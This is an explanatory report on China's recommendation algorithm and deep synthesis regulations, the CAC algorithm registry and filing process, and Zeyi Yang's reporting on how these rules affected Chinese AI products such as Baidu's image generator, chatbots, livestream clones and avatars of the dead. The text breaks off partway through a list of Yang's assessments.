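# Zeyi Yang on China's Deepfake Rules and Algorithm Registry

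## Who is Zeyi Yang, and what do the two rules require?

Matt Sheehan (2024) writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that China was the first country to bring detailed, binding rules on common uses of artificial intelligence into force. The first of these rules, the recommendation algorithm provisions, took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover the software that selects what people see in feeds, search results and shopping apps. They also created the algorithm registry, an online filing system in which companies describe their algorithms to the state and, in part, to the public. The second, the deep synthesis provisions, took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover algorithms that generate or edit text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, including deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's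 main internet regulator, drafted both sets of provisions and runs the registry.

The journalist Zeyi Yang reported on both rules for English-language readers. He covers Chinese technology for WIRED and previously wrote for outlets including Protocol, MIT Technology Review, Rest of World, the South China Morning Post and Nikkei Asia, according to the Shorty Awards' profile *Zeyi Yang*. As MIT Technology Review's China and East Asia reporter, he covered subjects from semiconductors and electric vehicles to generative AI and social media (MIT Technology Review's biography, *Zeyi Yang*). He also wrote the magazine's weekly newsletter, China Report. In August 2025, he and his WIRED colleague Louise Matsakis were launching another newsletter, Made in China, according to Walt Hickey's interview with Matsakis, *Louise Matsakis on Made In China* (2025).

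### The duty to file

The CAC published a draft of the recommendation algorithm provisions on 27 August 2021. It signed the final text on 31 December with the industry and information technology ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, which enforces competition law. Much of that text, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), does not concern synthetic media. It gives users a right to switch recommendations off (Article 17) and requires platforms that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest (Article 20). But Article 2 lists "generative or synthetic" algorithms first among the types covered, before personalised recommendation, ranking, search filtering and dispatching. Some makers of synthetic media therefore already had a duty to file ten months before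 the deep synthesis provisions took effect.

Under Article 24, a provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten working days of starting the service, it must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it proposes to make public. It must report later changes to this information within ten working days, and if it shuts the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing. The CAC or its provincial counterpart has thirty working days to respond to a filing (Article 25). Officials must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish it. They must refuse an incomplete one and explain why. On paper, they have no other ground for refusal. After a filing is accepted, the company must display its number on its site or app, with a link to the published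 information (Article 26).

Neither set of provisions defines the test for who must file. The test's wording goes back to security assessment rules that the CAC issued in 2018, which DigiChina translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Article 2 of those rules lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, group messaging, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that lets the public express opinions or that could incite people to "specific activities". On that reading, the test covers almost any consumer app with a comment section. It is less clear whether it covers a photo editor that only saves pictures to the user's phone.

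A provider that fails to file or to display its filing number faces a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem (Article 31). If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000. If a company used false materials to obtain its filing, the authorities cancel the filing and, in serious cases, impose the same suspension and range of fines (Article 33). The fines are small for a large platform, but a freeze on new content would badly hurt a news or video app.

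### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The second regulation has its origins in face-swapping. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user who called himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another actress, Yang Mi. It spread at once, and within two days he withdrew it and apologised. That August a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days and drew complaints about privacy and misinformation. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video that banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required labels on "false" audiovisual material. Sheehan thinks those rules were probably a hurried response to Zao.

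At this stage the Cyberspace Administration of China still used the word "deepfake". In its published answers to journalists about the audiovisual rules (2019), an official warned that deepfakes concentrated and amplified existing risks, and listed dangers to political security, national security and social stability. The Communist Party's Central Committee used the same word in December 2020, when it called for rules on the technology.

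The term "deep synthesis" came from industry. In May 2020 the Tencent Research Institute, the in-house policy think tank of the company behind the messaging app WeChat, published a report on the commercial prospects of AI-generated content. The report called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all such content, proposed "deep synthesis" as the neutral term, and urged governments not to rush into regulation. Sheehan found no earlier use of the term in Chinese state media. By January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft.

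There is no record of why the CAC adopted the term. Sheehan leaves open whether Tencent's lobbyists pressed for it or officials simply picked it up from policy debate. It is also unclear whether Tencent gained by the change. Regulators had been worrying about face swaps, but their final definition also covers machine-written text and image enhancement. Sheehan thinks the report may have contributed to a regulation with a wider reach and a somewhat milder tone. The CAC's own explanation for the draft was that people were using the technology to spread illegal information, defame others and impersonate them for fraud. DigiChina reproduces that explanation in Chinese below its translation, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

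### The deep synthesis provisions

The CAC published the draft on its own on 28 January 2022. Its director and the ministers of industry and information technology and of public security signed the final version, which has 25 articles, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, holds an English translation by China Law Translate, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

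The provisions apply to online services in mainland China that use the technology (Article 2). Article 23 lists techniques for generating or editing six kinds of content: text, such as question-and-answer dialogue; voices; music and other sound; faces and other biometric features in images and video; other image content; and digital characters and virtual scenes. The rules thus already covered chatbots when ChatGPT appeared, though the CAC wrote separate Interim Measures for generative AI the following year.

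Article 23 also defines three roles, any of which a company or an individual can fill. *Service providers* offer the service to the public. *Technical supporters* supply the technology behind it, such as a firm that licenses a voice-cloning model to an app. *Users* make, copy, publish or spread content with it. Users mainly face prohibitions, while providers have the most duties. Only providers must check identities, review and label content, and handle complaints. Technical supporters share the providers' duties on training data and consent for biometric editing (Article 14), reviewing algorithms and assessing their security (Article 15), filing (Article 19), and cooperating with inspectors (Article 21).

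The broadest of these, in Article 6, bars everyone from using a deep synthesis service to produce or spread information that other laws forbid, or for unlawful activities such as those that endanger national security, harm the nation's image, disturb economic or social order, or infringe other people's rights. Providers and users may not make or spread fake news. There is no exception for satire or parody, and no definition of "the nation's image".

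Labels come in two forms. Under Article 16 providers must attach a technical mark to everything their service generates or edits, in a way that does not interfere with use, and must keep logs. This is in effect a watermark. Under Article 17 they must add a conspicuous label, in a reasonable position, where certain services might confuse or mislead the public:

- chat and writing services that imitate a human being
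- synthetic or imitated voices
- face generation, face swapping, and manipulation of faces or posture
- realistic immersive scenes
- other services that generate content or alter it significantly

For anything else, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 bans anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide either kind of label. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added detail. In the Chinese text, the mark in the file's data is an "implicit" label and the one people can see or hear is an "explicit" label.

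The provisions impose two separate duties to assess security, one based on what a tool can do and the other on a service's reach. Under Article 15, providers and supporters must assess any model or template that generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information, or that produces objects and scenes that might involve national security, the national image or the public interest. They may do this themselves or hire a professional body. Under Article 20, a provider must carry out an assessment when it launches a product or function with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities.

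The same test of reach applies to filing. Article 19 requires providers that meet it to file as the recommendation algorithm provisions prescribe, so the existing registry took in deep synthesis services without a new system. Technical supporters must file "with reference to" that rule, which leaves some doubt whether they have to file only when the service they supply meets the test. Sheehan describes the duty as applying to technical supporters generally. China Law Translate's English version omits the Chinese original's reference to the earlier provisions and adds providers to a sentence that, in the original, names only supporters.

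A comparison with the draft shows where the CAC gave ground.

| | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support firms | Count as providers, with all their duties (Art. 2) | A separate role with fewer duties (Art. 23) |
| Who must file | Providers, with no test stated (Art. 19) | Providers that meet the public opinion test, and technical supporters (Art. 19) |
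| Visible labels | Obligatory for the listed services, with a position for each medium (Art. 14) | Obligatory where the listed services might confuse or mislead (Art. 17) |
| Unlabelled content | Provider must stop its spread until it carries a label (Art. 15) | No such article |
| Removing labels | No rule | Forbidden to everyone (Art. 18) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 22) | No sum; other laws and regulations apply (Art. 22) |

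Some of these concessions are smaller than they look. The duty to label unmarked synthetic content before passing it on remains in Article 9 of the recommendation algorithm provisions. The fine for failing to file also seems to remain, because those provisions themselves cover generative algorithms. The authorities also gained the power to require a provider or supporter to suspend updates, new registrations or other services if they find a significant information security risk (Article 21), which may matter more than any fine.

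### A face-swap app, step by step

Suppose a company runs an app that lets people put a friend's face onto an actor in a film clip and share the result in a public feed. The company licenses the face-swapping model from a second firm.

Before launch, the model firm and the app company must both do the Article 15 assessment, because the tool edits faces. The app company must also do the Article 20 assessment, because the app's public feed meets the public opinion test. Under the 2018 rules, the company submits the report to the local internet regulator and the police before the service goes online. The filing is formally due within ten working days after the service goes online. However, Article 13 requires app stores to check an app's assessments and filings and to act against violations, if necessary by keeping the app off the store. A cautious store could well ask for the filing number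 before listing the app, which would make filing a condition of being listed.

When a new user signs up, the company must verify the person's identity by mobile number, identity card number or the state's online identity service, and may not let an unverified person publish (Article 9). When the user uploads a photograph of the friend, the app must prompt the user to notify the person whose face is being edited and to obtain that person's separate consent (Article 14). Article 14 does not require the company to check whether the user asked. It also doesn't specify whose consent counts in a face swap, where the friend's face appears in the video but the software has replaced the actor's.

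The company must review both the upload and the finished video, by software or by hand, and maintain a database of features for recognising illegal and harmful material (Article 10). If the user chose a news bulletin instead of a film, and the friend now appears to announce a bank failure, the video is fake news under Article 6. The company must deal with the video, keep a record, report it to the authorities and take action against the user, from a warning up to closing the account. If the video has already spread, the company must also promptly refute it (Article 11).

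A harmless film clip passes review, and the app writes its technical mark into the file. Because face swapping is on the Article 17 list, the app also puts a visible notice on the picture wherever viewers might mistake the scene for real footage. The user can then post the video to the feed or download and share it elsewhere, but may not edit the notice out first.

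## What did Yang report about the rules' effect on Chinese AI products?

Yang discussed the two rules in separate reports on products and later rules. Between September 2022 and May 2024 he wrote for MIT Technology Review about an image generator, the first chatbots open to the Chinese public, cloned livestream sellers and avatars of the dead. The legal definition of deep synthesis covers all of these. But Yang seldom traced a product's behaviour to a particular rule, and some of the links between products and rules come from other reporters.

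### Baidu's image generator

In late August 2022 the Chinese search company Baidu released a demo of ERNIE-ViLG, a model that turns written prompts into pictures. It put the demo on its own platform and later on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yang (2022) reported in *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* that the model understood Chinese prompts better than its Western rivals. A Chinese video creator who compared them found that it drew Chinese historical figures, celebrities and food more accurately than OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion.

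Users soon noticed that the demo refused certain words. MIT Technology Review then ran its own test, and Yang reported these results:

| Prompt (in Chinese) | Result |
|---|---|
| Names of political leaders, including Xi Jinping and Mao Zedong | Blocked |
| "Revolution" | Blocked |
| "Climb walls", slang for using a VPN to get round state internet controls | Blocked |
| Yanhong (Robin) Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive | Blocked |
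| Tiananmen Square | No image |
| "Democracy" or "government" alone | Allowed |
| "Democracy Middle East" | Blocked |
| "British government" | Blocked |

Yang thought Tiananmen Square was probably missing because of the 1989 massacre, which China censors heavily. The blocked combinations are harder to explain, since a picture of the British government poses no obvious threat to Beijing. The filter may have been catching political prompts in general, including harmless ones. Yang doesn't say how many prompts the magazine tried, so the test is best treated as a spot check. The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* also reported the block on Tiananmen Square and added that prompts with the Chinese flag could fail. It credited the demo's first testers, so it may not be independent confirmation.

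The demo's error message changed within weeks. At first it read "Sensitive words found. Please enter again", which Yang called a surprisingly honest admission. By 12 September at the latest, it said that the content "doesn't meet relevant rules" and asked the user to adjust it. The new wording does not specify whether the rules are the state's or Baidu's. Baidu had published no explanation of its moderation policy, unlike the developers of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and it declined to comment to Yang.

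Badiucao, a Chinese-Australian political cartoonist, was among the first to find the filter. Much of his work attacks the Chinese government and its leaders, and he tried those subjects first, partly to see whether censorship had extended to the new technology. He told Yang that he opposes all moderation of image generators, including DALL-E 2's, because he thinks artists should decide what is acceptable in their own art. But he distinguished moderation based on widely shared moral standards from a government forbidding whatever it thinks harms the country.

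Giada Pistilli, Hugging Face's principal ethicist, thought the line between moderation and censorship was harder to draw because cultures and legal systems differ. She gave the example of religious symbols, which she said French secularism keeps out of public life and American secularism allows. She wanted Baidu to state in a published document whether it blocked words because the law required it or because it thought the content was wrong.

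Without such a document, nobody outside Baidu can say how far the law shaped the filter. Yang mentioned the coming deep synthesis provisions in a single sentence, writing that the government had proposed in January to ban AI-generated content that "endangers national security and social stability", and that the ban would cover models like ERNIE-ViLG. He did not write that the proposal had caused the filtering, and in September 2022 it was still a non-binding draft. Baidu may have been preparing for it. But Yang also gave an explanation that did not depend on the proposal. Chinese social media companies already kept their own lists of sensitive words, built from government instructions and their own operational decisions.

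The block on Robin Li's name looks more like a company decision than a legal duty, though a general ban on public figures, like DALL-E 2's ban on their faces, would have the same effect. The recommendation algorithm provisions were already in force and may also have had an influence, but Yang's article does not mention them.

Yang did not expect the filter to make ERNIE-ViLG fail. Chinese social media had thrived under strict censorship, and he thought ERNIE-ViLG and similar models might too because they were too useful to give up.

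### The chatbots leave their waitlists

Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its alternative to ChatGPT, in March 2023, two months after the deep synthesis provisions began to apply to chatbots, but most people in China could not use it. In *Chinese ChatGPT alternatives just got approved for the general public* (30 August 2023), Yang reported that Baidu and its rivals had kept users on waitlists or made them apply for access. He wrote that a main reason was the companies' concern that people would use the models to generate politically sensitive material. The bots already refused some questions, but a nationwide release would let far more people look for ways around the filters.

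That changed two weeks after the Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. Late on 30 August, the authorities disclosed a first batch of approved products, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. The batch included products from Baidu, Douyin Group, start-ups and research institutions. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone the next day. TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) reported that it topped the free download chart in Apple's App Store within 12 hours of the announcement. TechNode also cited local reports that Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek were about to release bots. Alibaba was not on the list, but a source in its cloud unit told a Chinese outlet that its chatbot had completed its filing and was ready to launch.

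Yang treated the approvals as permission from the CAC to serve the whole country. He noted that the Interim Measures had mentioned administrative licences without specifying which ones, and that the CAC had not announced who had applied or succeeded. The clause on licences requires one only where another law or administrative regulation does, so it does not explain the approvals. The Alibaba source's remark suggests that companies were treating a completed filing as a condition of launch, although the rules allow a company to file shortly after its service starts.

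The close timing makes this better evidence of regulation's effect than the ERNIE-ViLG test. Companies can have other reasons for a waitlist, such as a lack of computing power, and Bloomberg (2023) noted that American sanctions had deprived Chinese firms of the best chips for training. But a chip shortage would not ease for eight organisations on the same night. Bloomberg also reported that AI products for businesses faced less government scrutiny, which is consistent with regulators being most concerned about what reaches the public. The deep synthesis provisions had applied throughout the months of waitlists, so they cannot by themselves explain why access opened in August. The more likely cause is the Interim Measures and the approvals that followed them.

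When the news agency AFP tested Ernie Bot after its public release, the bot gave state-approved answers to taboo questions and sometimes refused to process them at all, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023). ERNIE-ViLG had returned an error message for forbidden subjects. Ernie Bot could also answer with the official line, which users may find harder to recognise as censorship.

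### Clones that sell around the clock

In September 2023 Yang reported on a more commercial use of deepfakes in *Deepfakes of Chinese influencers are livestreaming 24/7*, which explains how companies made AI copies of real people to sell goods online. At four in the morning, the shopping platform Taobao had dozens of energetic hosts, many of them such copies. Silicon Intelligence, a start-up in Nanjing, needed 30 minutes of video to clone a person in 2020 but only one minute by 2023. A basic clone cost about 8,000 yuan ($1,100), including a year's maintenance. Staff typed in the product's name and price, a language model wrote the script, and the avatar's mouth and body moved to match the speech. More advanced versions answered viewers' comments live. The company's chief executive, Sima Huapeng, told Yang that it had already made 400,000 virtual streamers.

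Yang says little about consent in this article. In the ordinary case he describes, human hosts supply footage of themselves for the clone, so consent is probably not in dispute. He does mention a swindler who in 2020 used a crude face swap to pose as a famous actor and cheat women out of thousands of dollars.

Yang reported that in May 2023 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, announced that all AI-generated video on its platform must carry a clear label and that a real person must operate any virtual influencer. Douyin had always banned recorded video from livestreams. A clone that talks for hours with almost no human input comes close to breaking that ban, though it is not exactly a recording. The government had also passed several laws on synthetic media and generative AI that would apply to these streams, but Yang thought their effect was still hard to judge because the technology was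 too new to have faced serious enforcement.

Yang does not name the deep synthesis provisions there or connect them to Douyin's announcement. The South China Morning Post's *TikTok's Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content* reported that Douyin said it had based its rules on the provisions. Douyin thus publicly attributed a change in its product to one of the two regulations, which is evidence that neither Baidu's silence nor the chatbot approvals provide. The provisions require the service that generates the content to label it, but Douyin shifted some of that burden to creators by telling them to label it and holding them responsible for the consequences of what they posted. Douyin also demanded a human operator, which the provisions do not require.

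The national rules also applied to Taobao, which was full of clones, so much of the difference between Taobao and Douyin came from the platforms' own policies. That difference persisted. Jason Koebler and Yang reported in *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* (2025) that Douyin still did not allow avatars from a company called PLTFRM and had been more reluctant than shopping platforms to adopt AI sellers.

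Other journalists later reported a problem with consent. China Daily (2025) described how the actress Wen Zhengrong appeared to be hosting three livestreams at once, wearing different outfits and selling different products. The forgers had either cut up old recordings or run her past livestreams through deep synthesis software that also altered the voice. Wen said they had infringed her image and likeness. By then, the duty to seek consent for edited faces and voices had been in force for almost three years.

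### Avatars of the dead

The following spring, Yang covered Chinese companies that sell avatars of dead people, who cannot consent to being copied. *Deepfakes of your dead loved ones are a booming Chinese business* (Yang, 2024) begins with Sun Kai, a co-founder of Silicon Intelligence, who has a weekly video call with a replica of his dead mother. The company's staff built it over four months from a photograph and some audio clips, and it can speak only a few prepared lines. At least half a dozen Chinese companies were selling such avatars, and thousands of people had paid for one. Yang wrote that the legal and ethical implications were not entirely clear.

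His newsletter on the same subject, *China has a flourishing market for deepfakes that clone the dead* (2024), shows that the practice extends beyond grieving families. Sima told him that about a third of the resurrections he had worked on were of public figures such as writers, thinkers and religious leaders. In 2023 an avatar of the opera singer Mei Lanfang, who died in 1961, addressed a festival in his home town and remarked on how much it had modernised. Yang lists consent and copyright among the unresolved questions but doesn't name any regulation.

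Yang was more definite on American radio. In an NPR interview transcribed in Texas Public Radio's *People are creating deepfakes of their dead relatives* (2024), the host, Scott Detrow, asked whether he could stop someone from making an avatar of him after his death. Yang said "there's no law saying what you can and can't do", but that most Chinese companies ask the immediate family for explicit consent, and some think every surviving relative should agree. In practice, a company cannot know how many relatives there are and has to trust the customer. Companies told Yang they had turned away people who asked whether an avatar could convince a bank that the dead person was still alive.

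That is wrong as a general statement. The deep synthesis provisions, which impose duties on consent and labeling, had been in force for 16 months. They also forbid unlawful uses, so a company that refused to help deceive a bank was following the law as well as its conscience. Yang's own article on livestream clones had mentioned laws on synthetic media eight months earlier. The legal scholar Kwan Yiu Cheng adds that China's Civil Code lets close relatives seek remedies if someone uses a dead person's likeness without consent.

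Yang may have meant that no rule dealt specifically with resurrection, which is a fair point. The provisions don't specify who can consent on behalf of someone who has died. The Civil Code remedy that Cheng describes is available to close relatives, who are also the usual customers, so it would do little for Detrow if his own family ordered the avatar against his wishes.

Yang told Detrow that if the practice continued, a law could come "very soon". Nearly two years later, in April 2026, the CAC published draft rules on "digital humans". The rules aim partly to stop people from making avatars that resemble someone without that person's consent, according to The Star's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'* (2026).

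## What did companies disclose, and to whom?

The CAC publishes only one part of a company's filing, a short text that the company writes for publication. It first released these texts in August 2022, putting thirty online from companies including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Weibo. Most were a single page with six short answers under headings such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism", according to Sheehan and Du's *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022).

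### What the public saw

Douyin's entry on its personalised recommendations is one of the fuller ones. The newsletter Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* has an English translation, in which the company describes roughly this process:

1. Douyin collects information about the user's device, location and behaviour, including clicks, follows, searches, downloads and purchases.
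2. From a pool of candidates, it selects content that may interest the user.
3. A deep learning model estimates how likely the user is to interact with each item, based on past clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes.
4. The system applies "sorting, scattering, intervention" and other mechanisms before it shows anything. Scattering presumably means spacing out similar videos.
5. The user's response becomes training data, which updates the user's profile and the next recommendations.

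Douyin adds that it tries to keep users out of an "information cocoon". Each round of recommendations includes some content from categories the user has rarely watched, plus a random item.

This is a fair outline of how a modern video feed works, but it would also fit many of Douyin's competitors. The company doesn't disclose how much a like counts relative to a minute of viewing, or what share of the content is unfamiliar. It also doesn't explain "intervention", which could mean that staff promote some videos, demote others, or both.

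Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list is closer to a formula. Weibo adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by a coefficient for the rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du thought someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

### What the regulator received

The CAC asked for more than it published. Its user manual for the registry, dated February 2022, contains screenshots of the forms that companies fill in. Both Sheehan and Du and Pekingnology worked through it, and between them they found these fields:

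| Part of the form | What the company supplies |
|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, address, licence, monthly active users |
| Product | Service offered, type of user, whether users must register under their real names, any earlier government approval, a short description of each function |
| Algorithm, basic | Type, name, version, launch date, field of use, a security self-assessment and the proposed public text |
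| Algorithm, detailed | A description of up to 200 characters, with the scenario, model and state of the data chosen from menus |
| Input data | Whether it includes biometric or identity information |
| Training data | Names of open-source and in-house data sets, with descriptions or sources |
| Algorithm strategy | Page not shown in the manual |
| Risks and how the company prevents them | Page not shown in the manual |

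Sheehan and Du describe the list of training data sets as a requirement, but Pekingnology reads the same part of the form as optional. If Pekingnology is right, the CAC may have learned little about the data used to train the algorithms.

The self-assessment is just as hard to judge from outside, because companies upload it as a PDF that the CAC doesn't publish. Sheehan and Du suspected that it dealt with control over public expression, given the regulation's emphasis, but it could also cover misuse of a model or attacks on it. They thought the assessments could be anything from cursory to comprehensive.

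On the missing "strategy" page, Pekingnology points to Article 12 of the recommendation algorithm provisions, which encourages companies to use tactics such as lowering the weight of content and "scattering interventions". Douyin publicly named similar mechanisms without explaining them. The CAC may therefore have received an explanation, but the manual is too incomplete to confirm this.

### Did companies hand over their algorithms?

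In August 2022, the BBC ran the headline "Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government", and Bloomberg's headline described Alibaba and ByteDance as sharing details of "prized algorithms". But Bloomberg's article noted that the public list contained no code and that nobody knew how much software the companies had revealed in private. A report carried by Modern Ghana also called the extent of disclosure unclear. In it, Angela Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, said regulators did not seem to have explicitly required companies to change their algorithms and were probably still at the "information collection stage".

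Companies shared details of their algorithms, but there is no good evidence that they handed over the software through the registry. Sheehan and Du concluded that filing did not appear to give the government direct access to the algorithms or their code, and wrote that further reporting supported this. The manual supports this reading too, as do the form's limits on file size. The self-assessment and the public text can each be up to 20 megabytes, which is ample for a report but far too small for a large platform's trained recommendation model. The two missing pages leave some room for doubt, and the CAC can also seek information through inspections.

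It is also unclear how much officials could have done with the code. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to the CAC at a meeting. Sheehan and Du thought the registry was useful at first in a more basic way, because it gave officials a rough picture of the country's influential algorithms and showed them where to ask for more information.

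Sheehan and Du also compared the filings with model cards, the short documents in which some AI developers describe a model's uses and limits. Model cards often report how well a model performs for different demographic groups, so outsiders can look for bias. The Chinese registry puts security first and reserves the assessment for the state.

### From one list to three

The registry began with recommendation algorithms. The deep synthesis provisions added a second list in 2023, and the Interim Measures led to a third, for generative AI services. The text of the Interim Measures only repeats the existing duties to assess security and file the algorithm, but in practice the CAC built a new procedure beside the old one, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise studied official documents and, between April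 and June 2024, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted.

There are now three routes:

| Route | Who uses it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation and deep synthesis services that meet the legal test, and technical supporters | The company submits forms and a self-assessment online; largely a formality |
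| Generative AI filing | Public-facing generative AI services | The company applies through the provincial regulator, which gets access to the model for testing; the CAC publishes a national list |
| Generative AI registration | Apps that call an already filed model directly, for example through an API (a connection between programs) | The local regulator registers the app |

A chatbot often goes through both of the first two. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, has a deep synthesis filing because the legal definition covers generated text as well as deepfakes. According to Bit Wise, Baidu filed Ernie twice under the deep synthesis provisions, once as a service provider for the consumer app and website, and once as a technical supporter for its business products.

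The generative AI filing gives the authorities much more information than the 2022 forms did. Companies submit a security self-assessment, their service agreement, their rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials still may not see the code, but companies give provincial officials accounts to test the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing, but they did not identify the testers. No official document sets out what the tests cover, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected politically and legally sensitive content to be the main concern.

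On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China replaced the old algorithm filing website with a joint filing system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. The public can search it by company, filing name or filing number. In its announcement, the agency did not mention any change in who must file.

### A filing or a licence?

The difference between filing and licensing matters because a company that needs a licence cannot launch a product without the state's approval. Two prominent scholars disagree about which one China required. Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices of the CAC and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with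 a model's safety and security.

The legal text supports Zhang's view, since it lets a company file after launch and obliges officials to accept a complete filing. But Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's, at least for generative AI. Regulators test the model before release, the company adjusts it, and the cycle can repeat several times until the CAC is satisfied. Yang treated the first chatbot approvals, in August 2023, as permission to serve the whole country, which also fits Sheehan's view better.

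The CAC publishes only successful registrations, though rejections would also be useful evidence. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. By August 2024, 190 models had been registered. In May, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr had estimated that China had 305 models, about 45 percent of them registered. The CAC had not necessarily blocked the rest, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned a public launch.

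Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape*, another ChinaTalk analysis, that reviewing a newly developed model usually takes two to five months. That is longer than the thirty working days officials formally have, although companies may spend part of the time revising their models. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The guidance makes the process easier for companies, but the CAC can still hold a product back.

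In practice, the generative AI filing works as a licence for most public-facing chatbots and image generators, while the older algorithm filing mostly does not. Zhang's description may still be accurate for firms that face only the lighter procedures. Bit Wise found that the process kept changing and could differ between companies.

### What the entries add up to

The published lists have become a source of data on China's AI industry. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the research firm Trivium China compiled the CAC's deep synthesis and generative AI records up to April 2025 and counted 3,739 tools, 3,234 from the deep synthesis list and 505 from the generative AI list. The public record for each tool contains little more than a number, a date, a name, the developer, the province, whether it serves consumers or businesses, and sometimes a very brief description. This is much less information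 about any one product than Douyin disclosed in 2022.

Trivium's count includes both large language models and programs that make product photos for online shops, and some tools may appear twice. The number of entries is also a poor measure of a company's technical strength. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66, while DeepSeek had three.

Trivium classed 834 records, or 22 percent, as state-linked. Its broad definition included university companies and firms in which a state fund held a minority stake, but it counted Huawei and ByteDance as private. It identified state links through bulk searches of official databases and checked only a sample by hand. There are signs of errors in the count. For example, Trivium gives the three big state telecoms companies a total of 75 tools, but its separate figures for them (41, 38 and 6) add up to 85. The 22 percent is best read as an estimate, as Trivium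 presents it.

Foreign companies accounted for 19 of the records, or 0.5 percent. Trivium found 13 such companies and warned that it might have missed joint ventures. Most were adding AI to an existing business, as IKEA did with a shopping assistant. Only the Australian design company Canva had registered a tool for other businesses to build on.

Yi-Ling Liu's January 2026 WIRED article on the registry gives the same percentages for state-linked and foreign filings, also using data to April 2025. The figures are not Yang's and probably come from Trivium rather than from a second count that would confirm Trivium's.

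The foreign filings have since come to include at least one from a well-known company. In July 2026 the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence and six other AI services running on phones had completed their filings, according to *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* by the state television reporter 张 (2026).

Qian later examined more than 6,000 records from the same two lists, up to November 2025, building partly on Trivium's work. Private companies still dominated both developing models and using them in products. But Qian also showed that the registry omits a lot. It generally lists a family of models once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry and most upgrades are not recorded. It also omits military systems, tools that companies use only internally, and services overseas.

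The official totals cover only the generative AI procedures, so they cannot be compared with Trivium's 3,739. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026. Apps built on other companies' models accounted for much of the recent growth. Local regulators registered 224 of them in September and October, compared with 46 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

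Some of the increase may reflect local subsidies. Qian found that dozens of cities paid companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, and that local governments cited the number of models as a sign of innovation. For example, in January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government advertised in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city had 30 percent of the country's filed models. The subsidies give companies a reason to file modest products even when the law might not require it.

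## How did Yang judge these rules as precedents, and has that judgement held up?

Yang gave his fullest assessment of China's approach in May 2023, when the CAC was preparing a third set of rules. It had published a draft on generative AI on 11 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Yang (2023), in *China isn't waiting to set down rules on generative AI*, his newsletter of 30 May, made four claims about the draft:

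- It mixed sensible limits on AI with China's tradition of aggressive intervention in the tech industry. By his account, he had also said this a week earlier on *Nothing Is Foreign*, a podcast from the Canadian broadcaster CBC.
- Together with existing rules on personal data, algorithms, deepfakes and cybersecurity, it was slowly forming a "web of rules" that helped the government deal with new technology.
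- The government's speed was a "double-edged sword", because officials who were busy writing a rule for each new product could neglect long-term strategy.
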